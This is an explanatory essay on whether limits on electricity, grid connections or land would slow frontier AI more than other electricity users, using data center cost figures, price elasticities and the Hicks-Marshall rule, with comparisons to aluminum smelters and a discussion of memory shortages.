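# Can limiting electricity, land or transmission slow AI more than the rest of the economy?

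## What would it mean to slow AI by limiting a shared input?

Artificial intelligence runs in data centers, which are buildings full of computers that need electricity, land and power lines. These are shared inputs because households, factories and hospitals use them too. The specialized chips inside data centers are less widely shared, since few other industries want them. Limits on the shared inputs became a political issue in the United States in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data center construction nationwide and New York paused new data centers for one year. Such limits may or may not slow frontier AI (the most capable general models and the research that produces them) more than they slow everything else on the same grid, and that question is separate from whether slowing AI is desirable.

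### What a frontier data center is

The basic unit is the server rack, a metal cabinet about the size of a refrigerator. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, describes a standard model with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic. That rack draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes, while a rack in an ordinary data center draws around 10. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators run liquid coolant over the chips, pass the heat to water and release it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs account for only about 40 percent of a site's power, with the rest going to cooling, networking and other equipment.

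Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, would cover 875 acres, cost $32 billion for construction and computing equipment, take about two years to build and use as much electricity as Seattle. The plan was to start on gas-fired power made at the site (on-site generation) and connect to the grid later.

People often confuse power, the rate at which a site draws electricity, with energy, the total it uses over a period. For large sites, power is measured in gigawatts (GW) and energy in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI data centers had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. Running at full capacity all year, they would use about 260 TWh. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), using International Energy Agency figures,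 estimates that AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh in 2025. The figures differ partly because the methods differ, and partly because capacity grew during the year and servers don't always run at full power.

The difference between power and energy matters for policy because a limit on grid connections restricts power (gigawatts), while a tax on electricity applies to energy (terawatt-hours). A data center that partly shuts down in the few hours when the grid is most strained frees a lot of power but barely reduces its annual energy use. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that this could free 76 GW in the United States if data centers cut their annual use by 0.25 percent, but notes that operators would already be doing it if it were easy.

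Electricity powers compute, the processing capacity that developers use for training, experiments and inference. Training is the long calculation that produces a model. Experiments are the trial runs, dead ends and unreleased models that come before it, and inference is answering users' requests once the model exists. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky shows figures (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), final training runs took less than a quarter of the compute used for research and development. Our World in Data calculates that training xAI's Grok 4 used about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2 percent of AI's electricity in 2025.

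*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, assumes that training used about 35 percent of AI servers' power in 2024 and will use about 20 percent in 2030, with the rest used to serve customers. The study's model has only those two categories, so experiments presumably count as training. On these figures, most of AI's electricity already goes to serving customers. A developer short of power could therefore serve fewer customers without cutting its research, and AI's electricity use would then fall by more than frontier research does.

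### How much electricity AI uses

| Place | All data centers | AI only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 1.5% (485 TWh) | about 0.5% (155 TWh) | Our World in Data |
| United States | about 5% | about 2% | Our World in Data |
| Ireland, 2025 | 23% (7.7 TWh) | no separate count | Central Statistics Office |

The Irish figure comes from metered use, and Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) found that the share had risen from 5 percent in 2015. The American figures are estimates. Smith and colleagues put data centers at 192 TWh, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, in 2024. In their model, use grows by 22 percent in 2025 and 29 percent in 2026, which would bring it to roughly 300 TWh in 2026, closer to 7 percent of the total than to 5. BloombergNEF's estimate in July 2026, as given in TechNews' *美國資料中心需求上修至 194 GW，2035 年將占全國 20% 用電* (2026), was 5.9 percent.

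*Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that hyperscale sites, the giant campuses of the largest technology companies, use about 2 percent of US electricity. AI's own share is also about 2 percent, but the match is a coincidence, because hyperscale sites do a lot of other computing and a lot of AI runs elsewhere.

Data centers take a much larger share of electricity in some states than the national average, including more than a quarter in Virginia, according to Our World in Data. AI is the fastest-growing part of that demand. Worldwide, electricity use at AI-focused centers rose by 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for data centers as a whole, according to estimates in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Smith and colleagues expect data centers to take 11.8 percent of US electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

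### Four kinds of limit

Talk of "restricting AI's power supply" slides between four quite different policies.

A government can keep total electricity supply below demand by blocking new power stations or closing old ones early. Some users then go without, but the policy does not determine which ones. That may depend on prices, on contracts that let a utility cut off certain customers first, or on rolling blackouts.

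One way to limit electricity use is to raise the price for everyone, most simply with a tax on each kilowatt-hour. Every user stays connected and chooses how much to cut back.

One way to limit a shared input is to slow new grid connections for everyone. Projects that want to join the grid already wait in an interconnection queue, and the wait grows if nobody builds transmission lines or hires engineers to study the applications. Existing customers keep the power they have, so the delay affects whoever was about to expand.

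A government can also deny power, permits or connections to one class of user. A data center pause, or moratorium, does this temporarily.

A supply shortfall, a general price rise and a slower queue are general limits because they aren't aimed at a particular industry, while a pause is targeted. Limits on land can also be general or targeted. A county can tighten zoning for every large building or only for data centers.

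A rule's wording doesn't reliably show whom it will affect most, though. A slower queue applies to everyone on paper, but it would disproportionately affect data centers, which account for about a third of the growth in US electricity demand that Smith and colleagues project from 2024 to 2030, far more than their share of present use. A pause on data centers would affect more than AI, because about two-thirds of the electricity that data centers use worldwide still goes to sites that are not focused on AI, such as those that handle email, banking, maps and video.

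### Measuring who gives way

Economists analyze this with two standard concepts, price elasticity and incidence. Price elasticity is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, a 10 percent price rise cuts use by about 3 percent. Incidence is who ends up bearing a cost, regardless of who is legally required to pay it. If a state taxes power stations and the stations raise their prices, households bear part of the tax even though they don't formally pay it.

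The selectivity ratio, which is not a standard term in economics, compares a limit's effect on AI with its effect on everyone else. It is the percentage fall in AI's use of an input divided by the percentage fall in everyone else's. If AI ends up with 20 percent less electricity and other users with 5 percent less, the ratio is 4. A ratio above 1 means the limit falls harder on AI. Because AI's use is growing so fast, its fall is measured against what AI would have used without the limit, so the fall can be large even while AI's actual use keeps rising. If a tax raises the price by the same percentage for everyone, the ratio is roughly AI's price elasticity divided by everyone else's. Such a tax is selective only if AI developers are more sensitive to price than other users.

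When AI's share of electricity is small, a selectivity ratio above 1 can still mean that other users lose far more electricity than AI does. If AI uses 2 percent of US electricity, other users give up 49 kilowatt-hours for every one that AI gives up at a ratio of 1, and about 5 at a ratio of 10. In general, they give up (1 − s) / (s × R) kilowatt-hours for each one that AI gives up, where s is AI's share and R is the selectivity ratio. The figure is much lower in places where the share is larger. Irish data centers as a group use 23 percent of the country's electricity, so at a ratio of 1 other users lose only a little over 3 kilowatt-hours for each one that data centers lose. Kilowatt-hours are a crude measure of harm, since some uses are easier to give up than others.

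### Who wants limits, and who opposes them

Most of the pressure has little to do with AI risk and comes from households and firms that object to the cost of electricity. Capacity prices, which pay power plants to be available, rose nearly tenfold in two years on the grid serving much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Debate Arguments, a newsletter that sets out the case for a pause, blames data centers for most of the rise. Their share of the blame is disputed, but voters acted on the belief that data centers raised their bills. *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (Barrett, 2026) reported that power bills became a ballot issue in the November midterms. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counted 35 percent of the 34 governors elected as backing bans or pauses.

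Environmental groups object to water use, local air pollution and the new gas plants. In New York, they and many upstate residents want the governor to sign a law stricter than the existing pause, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). People worried about AI risk, a smaller group, see construction as something a government can actually stop, and hope that stopping it will slow the training of more capable models.

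The AI industry and, less predictably, the building trades oppose such limits. Marc Levy of the Associated Press described union members attending packed council meetings to answer complaints that technology executives rarely face in person. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that governments should speed up connections for all projects, including hospitals and housing, "rather than restricting one category of demand."

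The supporters agree on the measure but not on what would count as success. If a pause in one state sends a data center to the next, local ratepayers may be happy even though AI has not slowed. A tax that raised everyone's electricity price might slow AI a little, but ratepayers are already complaining about higher prices.

### The chain a limit has to complete

Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, oppose a pause because they think it would work: "Pausing data centers is pausing AI." Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, in the Asterisk essay *Pausing isn't policy*, shares many of the worries behind the Sanders bill but doubts its mechanism. Purser calls it a "double-bank shot", in which the government regulates buildings to constrain compute, and constrains compute to pause capabilities. This description is more useful because it shows the steps at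 which a limit could fail. A limit that is both effective and selective has to meet five conditions.

1. It must reduce the power that AI gets. Electricity costs little next to chips, as Ostrovsky points out, so developers may simply outbid other users or generate their own.
2. Less power must mean less compute. That holds only if power is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the present limit. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027, and where memory is what holds a developer back, a slightly smaller power supply changes nothing. Chips also do more with each watt every year.
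3. The compute must not reappear abroad. Economists call the share of a cut that growth elsewhere offsets leakage. Distance is little protection: by Epoch AI's arithmetic, a signal from Texas takes about a twentieth of a second to reach Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a long answer.
4. Less compute must slow research, and not only the service that customers get.
5. The cost to everyone else must be acceptable.

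Each offset shrinks what remains of a limit's effect on AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit takes 20 percent of the power American AI would have had and 2 percent of everyone else's, a selectivity ratio of 10. If better chips make up a quarter of AI's loss, its compute falls by 15 percent. If two-thirds of the missing compute then turns up in other countries, the net fall is 5 percent, while other users still lose the full 2 percent of their power. Developers can also decide how much of the 5 percent falls on their researchers.

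## Who cuts back when electricity costs more?

A shortage or tax that raises everyone's electricity price slows AI selectively only if AI developers cut back more than other users do. That seems unlikely at first, because they spend little on power compared with chips. Economists can estimate the size of the cutback with a rule that is about a century old.

### The Hicks-Marshall rule

The rule takes its name from the British economists John Hicks and Alfred Marshall. It gives the price elasticity of a producer's demand for one of its inputs:

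elasticity = (1 − s) × σ + s × ε

Here s is the cost share, the fraction of the producer's total cost spent on the input. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the producer can replace the input with others. If electricity becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to everything else, the producer uses σ percent less of it relative to everything else. The last term, ε, is the price elasticity of demand for the finished product. For a data center, ε is the percentage drop in the amount of computing customers buy when computing costs 1 percent more.

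If a data center spends 7 percent of its budget on electricity, a 1 percent rise in the electricity price raises its costs by 0.07 percent. If the owner passes this on, customers buy 0.07 × ε percent less computing, and the site needs the same percentage less power. This is the scale effect, s × ε. The rest of the formula, (1 − s) × σ, is the substitution effect, the power an operator saves while producing the same amount of computing, for instance through better cooling or more efficient chips. The factor (1 − s) appears because other inputs have to make up for the missing power. When electricity is a small share of costs, a slight increase in the other inputs is enough, so nearly all of the change in proportions comes from using less electricity.

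The formula assumes constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and enough competition for producers to pass cost increases on in full. It lumps all other inputs together and holds their prices fixed. It also assumes that anyone can buy as much power as they want at the going price, which isn't true of a developer waiting for a grid connection. It works best for small price changes. The assumption of fixed prices for other inputs is a poor fit for AI. Chips are scarce and their makers earn high margins, so weaker demand from AI might bring chip prices down. Developers would then cut back less than the formula predicts.

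By the formula for this rule, which lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call the "fundamental law of factor demand", a smaller cost share means a weaker response to an input's price only if ε is larger than σ. A producer who can easily swap power for something else may cut back a lot even when the bill is small. People tend to assume that producers hardly react to the price of an input that makes up little of their costs, but the notes describe this supposed consequence of the rule as more of a riddle than a law.

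### Electricity's share of the cost

Epoch AI has modeled the annual cost of a typical American data center with 1 GW of computing equipment. Owning and running it costs $8.5 billion a year, counting servers, buildings, land, taxes, staff and power. The site needs 14 percent more power than the computers alone, mainly for cooling, and the model has it running at 71 percent of capacity on average. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is $83.4 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the electricity bill comes to:

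1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.4 per MWh ≈ $0.59 billion a year

That is 7 percent of the total, so doubling the price of power would raise the cost of the site by about 7 percent.

Electricity's share of the total depends on how long the computing equipment lasts. If it lasts three years, Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls to 4.5 percent. If it lasts seven years, the total is about $7 billion and the share is 8.4 percent. The investor-news article *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2026) gives a much larger electricity bill of about $1.3 billion. However, it uses a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the figure works out only if the site runs at full power all year. Even then, electricity would be about 14 percent of the total. A frontier developer also pays researchers, so electricity is a smaller share of its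 costs than of its data center's.

The site's owner spends about $1,200 for every megawatt-hour the site uses, including $83 for the electricity.

An aluminum smelter is close to the opposite case. It makes metal by passing a current through molten salt and dissolved alumina, and it draws hundreds of megawatts day and night. Matt Meenan of the Aluminum Association, a trade group, told S&P Global (2026) that a single smelter needs about 11 TWh of electricity a year, roughly as much as Boston uses and 50% more than Epoch AI's data center. Yet the smelter that Emirates Global Aluminium plans to build in Oklahoma would cost $4 billion, less than half what the data center costs its owner each year.

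If the price of power rose from $40 to $100 per MWh, a smelter using 11 TWh a year would pay $660 million more a year. The data center would pay about $425 million more, which is about 5 percent of its costs. The smelter would also have trouble passing the increase on to its customers, who can buy imported metal. With invented but plausible values for a smelter (s = 0.3, σ = 0.1 and ε = 3), the rule gives an elasticity of 0.97. For the data center, with s = 0.07, the same σ and ε = 1, it gives 0.16.

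### How strongly other users respond

Most electricity users are not smelters, and the largest body of evidence on them comes from *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (Kudela, Havranek and colleagues, 2026), which gathers 4,720 estimates from 462 studies, using data from 1934 to 2024. Its preferred elasticity is 0.16 within about a year of a price change and 0.38 in the long run, once people have replaced appliances, machines and buildings. The raw averages are higher, at 0.27 and 0.58, but the preferred figures correct for researchers' tendency to publish large, statistically significant effects more readily than small ones.

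Their short-run estimate is even lower, at 0.09, in the eight studies with the most credible designs, such as randomized experiments. One of the eight followed more than 250 communities and found an elasticity of 0.09 six months after prices changed and 0.27 after two years. Users are therefore much less flexible under a limit that lasts a summer than under one that lasts a decade.

The earlier *A meta-analysis on the price elasticity of energy demand* (Labandeira, Labeaga and López-Otero, 2016) gives higher elasticities for electricity, 0.21 in the short run and 0.69 in the long run. It draws on 416 papers about electricity and other fuels. It does not make the same correction for publication bias, which may explain part of the gap.

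Both teams find some evidence that industry responds less to prices than households do. When Kudela and colleagues give more weight to precise estimates, the long-run elasticity is 0.43 for households, 0.28 for commercial users and 0.17 for industry, though the simple averages are much closer together. Labandeira and colleagues suggest that, in the short run, factories' energy use follows the business cycle more than it follows prices.

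This can be true even if smelters cut back first, because "industry" also includes food plants and car factories. Power is a minor cost for them, as it is for data centers, so the Hicks-Marshall rule predicts a weak response from both. Studies that follow existing factories may also miss those that were never built because power was too expensive.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Take a grid on which everyone together uses 100 units of electricity, of which AI uses 2, about its share in the United States. AI's elasticity is the 0.16 calculated above:

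(0.93 × 0.1) + (0.07 × 1) ≈ 0.16

Only the cost share in that line comes from data. A σ of 0.1 means operators can save little power without cutting output, and an ε of 1 means customers' total spending on computing stays the same when its price changes. Everyone else's elasticity is 0.3, between the short-run and long-run figures that Kudela and colleagues prefer.

Now the government removes 5 units of supply. The price has to rise until total use has fallen by 5:

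(2 × 0.16 + 98 × 0.3) × price rise = 5

The price therefore rises by about 17 percent. AI's electricity use falls by 2.7 percent, or 0.05 units, while everyone else's falls by 5 percent, or 4.95 units. The selectivity ratio is about 0.5, meaning that AI's percentage cut is about half that of other users. Other users account for about 99 percent of the total reduction.

The table repeats the calculation with published elasticities for everyone else and keeps AI's at 0.16.

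| Everyone else's elasticity | Price rise | Fall in AI's use | Fall in others' use | Selectivity ratio | Others' part of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (Kudela and colleagues, best-designed short-run studies) | 55% | 8.8% | 4.9% | 1.8 | 96.5% |
| 0.16 (Kudela and colleagues, short run) | 31% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.0 | 98.0% |
| 0.21 (Labandeira and colleagues, short run) | 24% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 0.8 | 98.5% |
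| 0.30 (the example) | 17% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 0.5 | 98.9% |
| 0.38 (Kudela and colleagues, long run) | 13% | 2.1% | 5.1% | 0.4 | 99.1% |
| 0.69 (Labandeira and colleagues, long run) | 7% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 0.2 | 99.5% |

The selectivity ratio varies a lot, and it exceeds 1 if other users are as unresponsive as the best-designed studies suggest. But the top row probably overstates the policy's selectivity. A data center can't improve its efficiency much within a few months either, so AI's own short-run elasticity is likely to be below 0.16. The formula is also least reliable for a price rise as large as 55 percent.

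The last column hardly changes, because AI uses so little of the total. AI would absorb half of the cut in the example only if its elasticity were 14.7, far higher than any economists have found for electricity. Even if data centers used 25 of the 100 units, roughly their share in Virginia, other users would absorb about 85 percent of the cut.

The example also assumes that the price rises by the same percentage for everyone. But a tax set in cents per kilowatt-hour raises a low rate by a larger percentage than a high one, and large industrial customers usually pay less than households. If all other users paid twice the data centers' rate, the selectivity ratio in the example would double to about 1.1, though other users would still account for 98 percent of the cut.

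AI's electricity use also falls by more than its computing does. When the price rises by 17 percent, the substitution effect accounts for 1.6 of the 2.7 percentage points, which is power the operator saves without computing any less. Computing itself falls by only 1.2 percent, the scale effect (0.07 × 1 × 17). A σ higher than 0.1 would therefore make a power shortage look more selective without slowing AI any further.

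Cutting computing substantially through price alone would take an extreme electricity price. With an ε of 1, computing must become about 25 percent more expensive before customers buy a fifth less. On Epoch AI's figures, that means raising the power price by $300 per megawatt-hour, from $83 to over $380. If other users faced the same proportional increase and kept an elasticity of 0.3, they would use more than a third less electricity. Elasticities are unreliable that far outside normal experience, but many other users would clearly cut back severely before AI lost a fifth of its computing. Developers who generate their own power would also avoid part of the increase.

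### Smelters and data centers

American aluminum smelters, for example, need very cheap power. Alcoa's chief financial officer, Molly Beerman, told an investor conference in December 2025 that the company looks for a price of $30 to $40 per MWh, while data centers pay more than $100, S&P Global reported. Alcoa runs two of the country's four working smelters. Beerman didn't think those two were competing directly with data centers, but she said any new smelter would compete with data centers "paying a lot more than what is needed for an economic smelter."

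The Aluminum Association has a similar estimate. It calculates that a company would need a 20-year contract at $40 per MWh or less to justify building a smelter, and similar terms to restart an idle one, according to Gallucci's *US aluminum producers need cheap, clean power*. Contracts with new wind and solar projects cost $50 to $60 per MWh, so a smelter would struggle to find affordable power even if no data center were bidding. Microsoft and other technology companies have signaled that they will pay more than $100 per MWh for power from nuclear and gas plants.

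A data center developer ended up with the grid connection of the Hawesville aluminum smelter in Kentucky (Plautz 2026, *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*). Century Aluminum closed the smelter in 2022, blaming the rise in natural gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Century later won a federal grant of up to $500 million for a new, more efficient smelter, and in 2024 its chief executive said he was considering northern Kentucky for it. The company then spent well over a year looking for affordable power.

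In January 2026 Century announced that it would build in Oklahoma instead, as a partner in the Emirates Global Aluminium project. It then announced the sale of Hawesville to TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner that now develops data centers. TeraWulf gets high-voltage lines, a working substation and about 480 megawatts of available power, with room to add more. Kentucky officials had hoped the new smelter would replace the lost jobs, but the data center should replace only a fraction of them.

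The Hawesville smelter shut before the current building boom, so AI didn't close it. American smelting was already in long decline, from 33 plants in 1980 to 25 in 2000 and four today. Gallucci traces the decline to the restructuring of electricity markets and to cheap Chinese metal. But AI made the idle plant's connection worth more to a data center than to a smelter, which makes a restart very unlikely. Industrial demand is therefore lost more through factories that don't reopen or never get built than through factories switching off.

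Century's move also shows that governments can change who cuts back. Oklahoma had the fourth-lowest average electricity price of any state in 2024, and it offered the Emirates smelter more than $275 million in incentives, including discounted power. Nearly every smelter outside the United States has some government backing, usually cheap electricity. If a government protects smelters from a shortage this way, other users have to use less power.

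Smelters are also among the first to cut back during short emergencies. The Australian government pays Alcoa to stop part of a smelter for about an hour when the grid is under stress, and Rio Tinto's Tiwai Point smelter in New Zealand is paid to use less power in dry seasons, when hydroelectric reservoirs run low. *The Flexibility Illusion* (2026), a newsletter article, estimates that industrial users can bear prices of $60 to $160 per MWh and data centers 50 to 1,000 times as much. Data centers can bear higher prices, but that multiple looks far too high. On Epoch AI's figures, a data center that just covers its costs earns about $1,200 per MWh, roughly 8 to 20 times the industrial range.

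### What researchers have measured at data centers

No published study appears to have measured how much less electricity AI data centers use when its price rises. One obstacle is a lack of data. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) studies how data centers affect other people's prices, but it had no data on how much power the sites used and assumed that they ran at 50 percent of capacity. Epoch AI assumes 71 percent, which would mean the same building uses over 40 percent more electricity. Utilities also count data centers as commercial customers in some states and industrial in others, so official sales figures don't separate them out.

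Another obstacle is that AI may itself raise electricity prices. In *Certificates without Electrons?*, Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) compared areas near AI data centers with similar areas elsewhere, before and after companies released large models. In the most affected part of PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale prices rose by up to 25 percent. If AI pushes up local prices, high prices and high AI use will tend to occur together, and a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that higher prices lead data centers to use more electricity.

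Modelers have had to assume the missing numbers. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added an AI sector to a long-range model of the American energy system. They tried price elasticities of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 for AI services, based partly on research about internet services, and AI's electricity use changed by no more than 5 percent in either direction. It changed by as much as 150 percent when they varied how strongly AI demand grows with income. The Hicks-Marshall rule predicts a weak price effect when electricity is a small part of the cost, but this result follows from the model's assumptions, so it can't confirm them. *AI for AI* (2026), a simplified model of the Texas market, likewise gives data centers and traditional users separate price-response functions.

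Prices may have more influence on when and where data centers use power than on how much they use. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou, 2026) simulated 11 data center sites in Texas whose operators could delay jobs, move them between their own sites or drop a few. Electricity bills fell by about 7 to 29 percent, depending on the operator and the season, while the operators still completed at least 95 percent of the work. But their combined peak demand rose by almost 30 percent because the operators shifted work to the same cheap hours. A price rise that left no hour or place cheaper than another would offer none of these savings.

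According to an article on Energy Central, the economist Severin Borenstein thinks data centers rarely adjust their electricity use when the grid is strained because they lack the incentive, not the ability. That is consistent with electricity being a small share of their costs. It also means their past behavior may be a poor guide to what they would do if prices in those few hours were high enough.

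The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Bitcoin miners, who also fill large buildings with specialized computers. *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026) examined miners' hourly electricity use in three parts of Texas in 2021 and 2022. To isolate the effect of price, the study used changes in wind generation, which move the power price for reasons unrelated to the miners. In hours with comparable grid conditions, the elasticity was about 0.3, meaning that a 1 percent higher price reduced miners' electricity use by about 0.3 percent. Miners responded even more strongly to a transmission charge based on each customer's use when demand is highest, which is usually on summer afternoons. On those afternoons in 2022, they cut their use by roughly 39 percent.

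Large computing sites can cut their power use quickly when doing so is profitable. Cryptocurrency miners have a much stronger reason to do this than AI developers, because electricity is the miners' main running cost.

### If AI revenue disappoints

In a slump, AI developers might no longer be indifferent to the price of power. The boom already strains the finances of the companies behind it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth would depend on savings or outside money. If lenders pulled back, or customers valued AI less than developers hope, a higher power bill might stop projects that would go ahead today.

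Majumder's results give this objection some support. With the same machines on the same grid, miners responded much less to electricity prices when the hashprice, the revenue they could expect from a given amount of computing, was high. Their elasticity was about 0.5 when the hashprice was at its 25th percentile, 0.3 at the median and close to zero at the 75th percentile.

But miners operate much closer than AI data centers to the point where switching off saves money. At Majumder's reference hashprice of $0.15 a day for each terahash per second of computing, a machine that draws an illustrative 40 watts per terahash per second earns about $156 per MWh. Texas power prices sometimes exceed that. An AI data center needs about $1,200 per MWh to cover all its costs. If it earned only half that, the owner would lose a lot of money on the investment, but each megawatt-hour would still bring in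 $600 and cost $83. Because the owner has already paid for the chips, it would be better to keep them running. Maintenance and staff narrow the margin a little, but power would still have to become several times more expensive before switching off made sense.

Unbuilt sites are more vulnerable because their developers can still abandon them. In the Hicks-Marshall rule, ε is higher when customers are more sensitive to price. With the other numbers in the worked example unchanged, ε would have to rise from 1 to 3 before AI became as responsive as everyone else. For the selectivity ratio to reach 2, ε would have to exceed 7, meaning that a 1 percent increase in the price of computing would reduce demand by more than 7 percent.

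Higher interest rates could make electricity matter less, because they raise the annual cost of chips and buildings and so lower electricity's share of total costs. A glut of cheap chips would raise that share. If everything except power cost half as much, electricity's share would rise from 7 to 13 percent, and AI's elasticity in the example would rise from 0.16 to 0.22.

A slump would reduce AI's use of electricity, but the limit would not be the cause. Because data centers would demand less power, the same limit on supply would also raise the price of electricity by less.

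## Is electricity what limits frontier AI, and can developers do without the grid?

A higher electricity price would slow AI only a little, but a developer whose site has no grid connection can't buy grid power at any price. How much computing the developer loses depends on whether it was already short of something else and whether it can get power another way.

### Binding constraints and shadow prices

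Suppose a developer has enough chips to use 8 GW and enough power for 10 GW. It can run 8 GW of computing. If a government takes away 1 GW of power, nothing changes, because that gigawatt was idle. If the government takes away 3 GW, the developer can run only 7 GW, so a 30 percent cut in power reduces its computing by 12.5 percent. In symbols, with chips and power both measured in gigawatts:

computing = min(chips, power)

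Chips are the binding constraint here until the power supply falls below 8 GW.

An input's shadow price is the value of one more unit of it. While chips are the binding constraint, an extra gigawatt would sit idle, so power's shadow price is zero. Once power is the binding constraint, its shadow price can be far above its market price. If an owner has bought chips and can't switch them on, another megawatt-hour is worth roughly $1,200, which is what the typical site in Epoch AI's analysis must earn per megawatt-hour to cover its costs. That site pays the grid $83 per megawatt-hour.

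Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put the value much higher in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimate that a gigawatt of computing can bring in $100 billion a year from customers who pay to use a developer's models. With Epoch AI's assumptions about electricity use, that is about $14,000 per megawatt-hour. The figure holds only if the whole site serves paying customers at today's prices, and much of a frontier developer's computing goes to research that earns nothing yet.

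### Power or chips?

In late 2025 the heads of the big cloud companies mostly blamed power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that power was the company's biggest problem and spoke of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in." TechRadar quoted the line as a description of Microsoft's current stock, but in the longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he said chips might pile up if Microsoft couldn't finish buildings close to power fast enough. He added that he was short of "warm shells" (buildings ready for servers), not chips, and that shortage is partly a construction problem.

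Amazon's Andy Jassy was more tentative, telling analysts in October 2025 that "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that it might later move to chips, The Stack reported. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, goes further and claims that the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already own. By contrast, Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

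Then memory ran short. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and each new generation of chips needs more of it. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a leading GPU system had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. High-bandwidth memory takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the IEA thinks the shortage could last until at least late 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a warning from the leadership of SK hynix, a major memory maker, that it could last until 2030.

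By July 2026, Amazon had raised its planned capital spending for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion because the shortage had pushed up memory costs, Fortune (2026) reported. CEO Andy Jassy said that even this wouldn't buy enough capacity to meet demand. He expected capacity to fall short in 2027 too, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*.

The IEA calls memory a binding constraint on the production of AI servers, and electricity a binding constraint on building data centers in some areas. Memory limits how many AI servers the world can make in a year, while grid connections limit where those servers can run and how soon they can start. An owner who can't power servers at a site in Virginia can install them in Texas, but changing sites doesn't help with a memory shortage.

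Memory production limits how many AI servers can be built, but it still allows AI to grow very fast. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, which is close to the 30 GW that existed worldwide at the end of 2025.

Finance may limit some companies more than electricity does, because a company that can't borrow more wouldn't build faster if it had more power. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data center at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including the computers. Leading cloud companies planned to spend $715 billion in 2026, which would buy 14 to 18 GW if all of it went on such sites. In October, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening gap between Microsoft, whose cash flow had beaten forecasts, and rivals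 that had to raise more money from investors.

Executives' statements are also weak evidence. They have reasons to blame power, which governments can help with, and they rarely separate the causes. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, for example, named power, land and supply chains together in a February 2026 remark collected by the investor Tunguz. Companies' spending is better evidence. Buyers bid memory up to ten times its old price, as one would expect if memory were a binding constraint. Developers can't simply buy an earlier grid connection, so the scarcity of connections shows up in the billions of dollars they are spending on their own power plants to avoid the wait. Some of that money is for sites that will open after the memory shortage eases.

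Memory looks like the tighter limit on the world's total AI computing in late 2026, though power looks tighter at many American sites. A small cut in the electricity available to AI would therefore mainly change where and when new servers start running. But if new power were frozen, any spare capacity would soon run out, because up to 25 GW of new servers are arriving each year, or about 2 GW a month.

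Market conditions might also change before a limit adopted today takes effect. New memory factories should start to ease the memory shortage in 2027 and 2028. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecasts a power shortage in the summer of 2028. If both forecasts hold, power will become the tighter constraint as memory supply improves.

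### Agreeing to be cut off

Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks. A data center that agrees to disconnect in those hours can often connect before anyone builds new lines for it. Ostrovsky's estimate of 76 GW assumes data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, equivalent to about 22 hours of use at full power.

For Epoch AI's typical site, losing 0.25 percent of its output costs about $21 million a year, less than 4 percent of its electricity bill.

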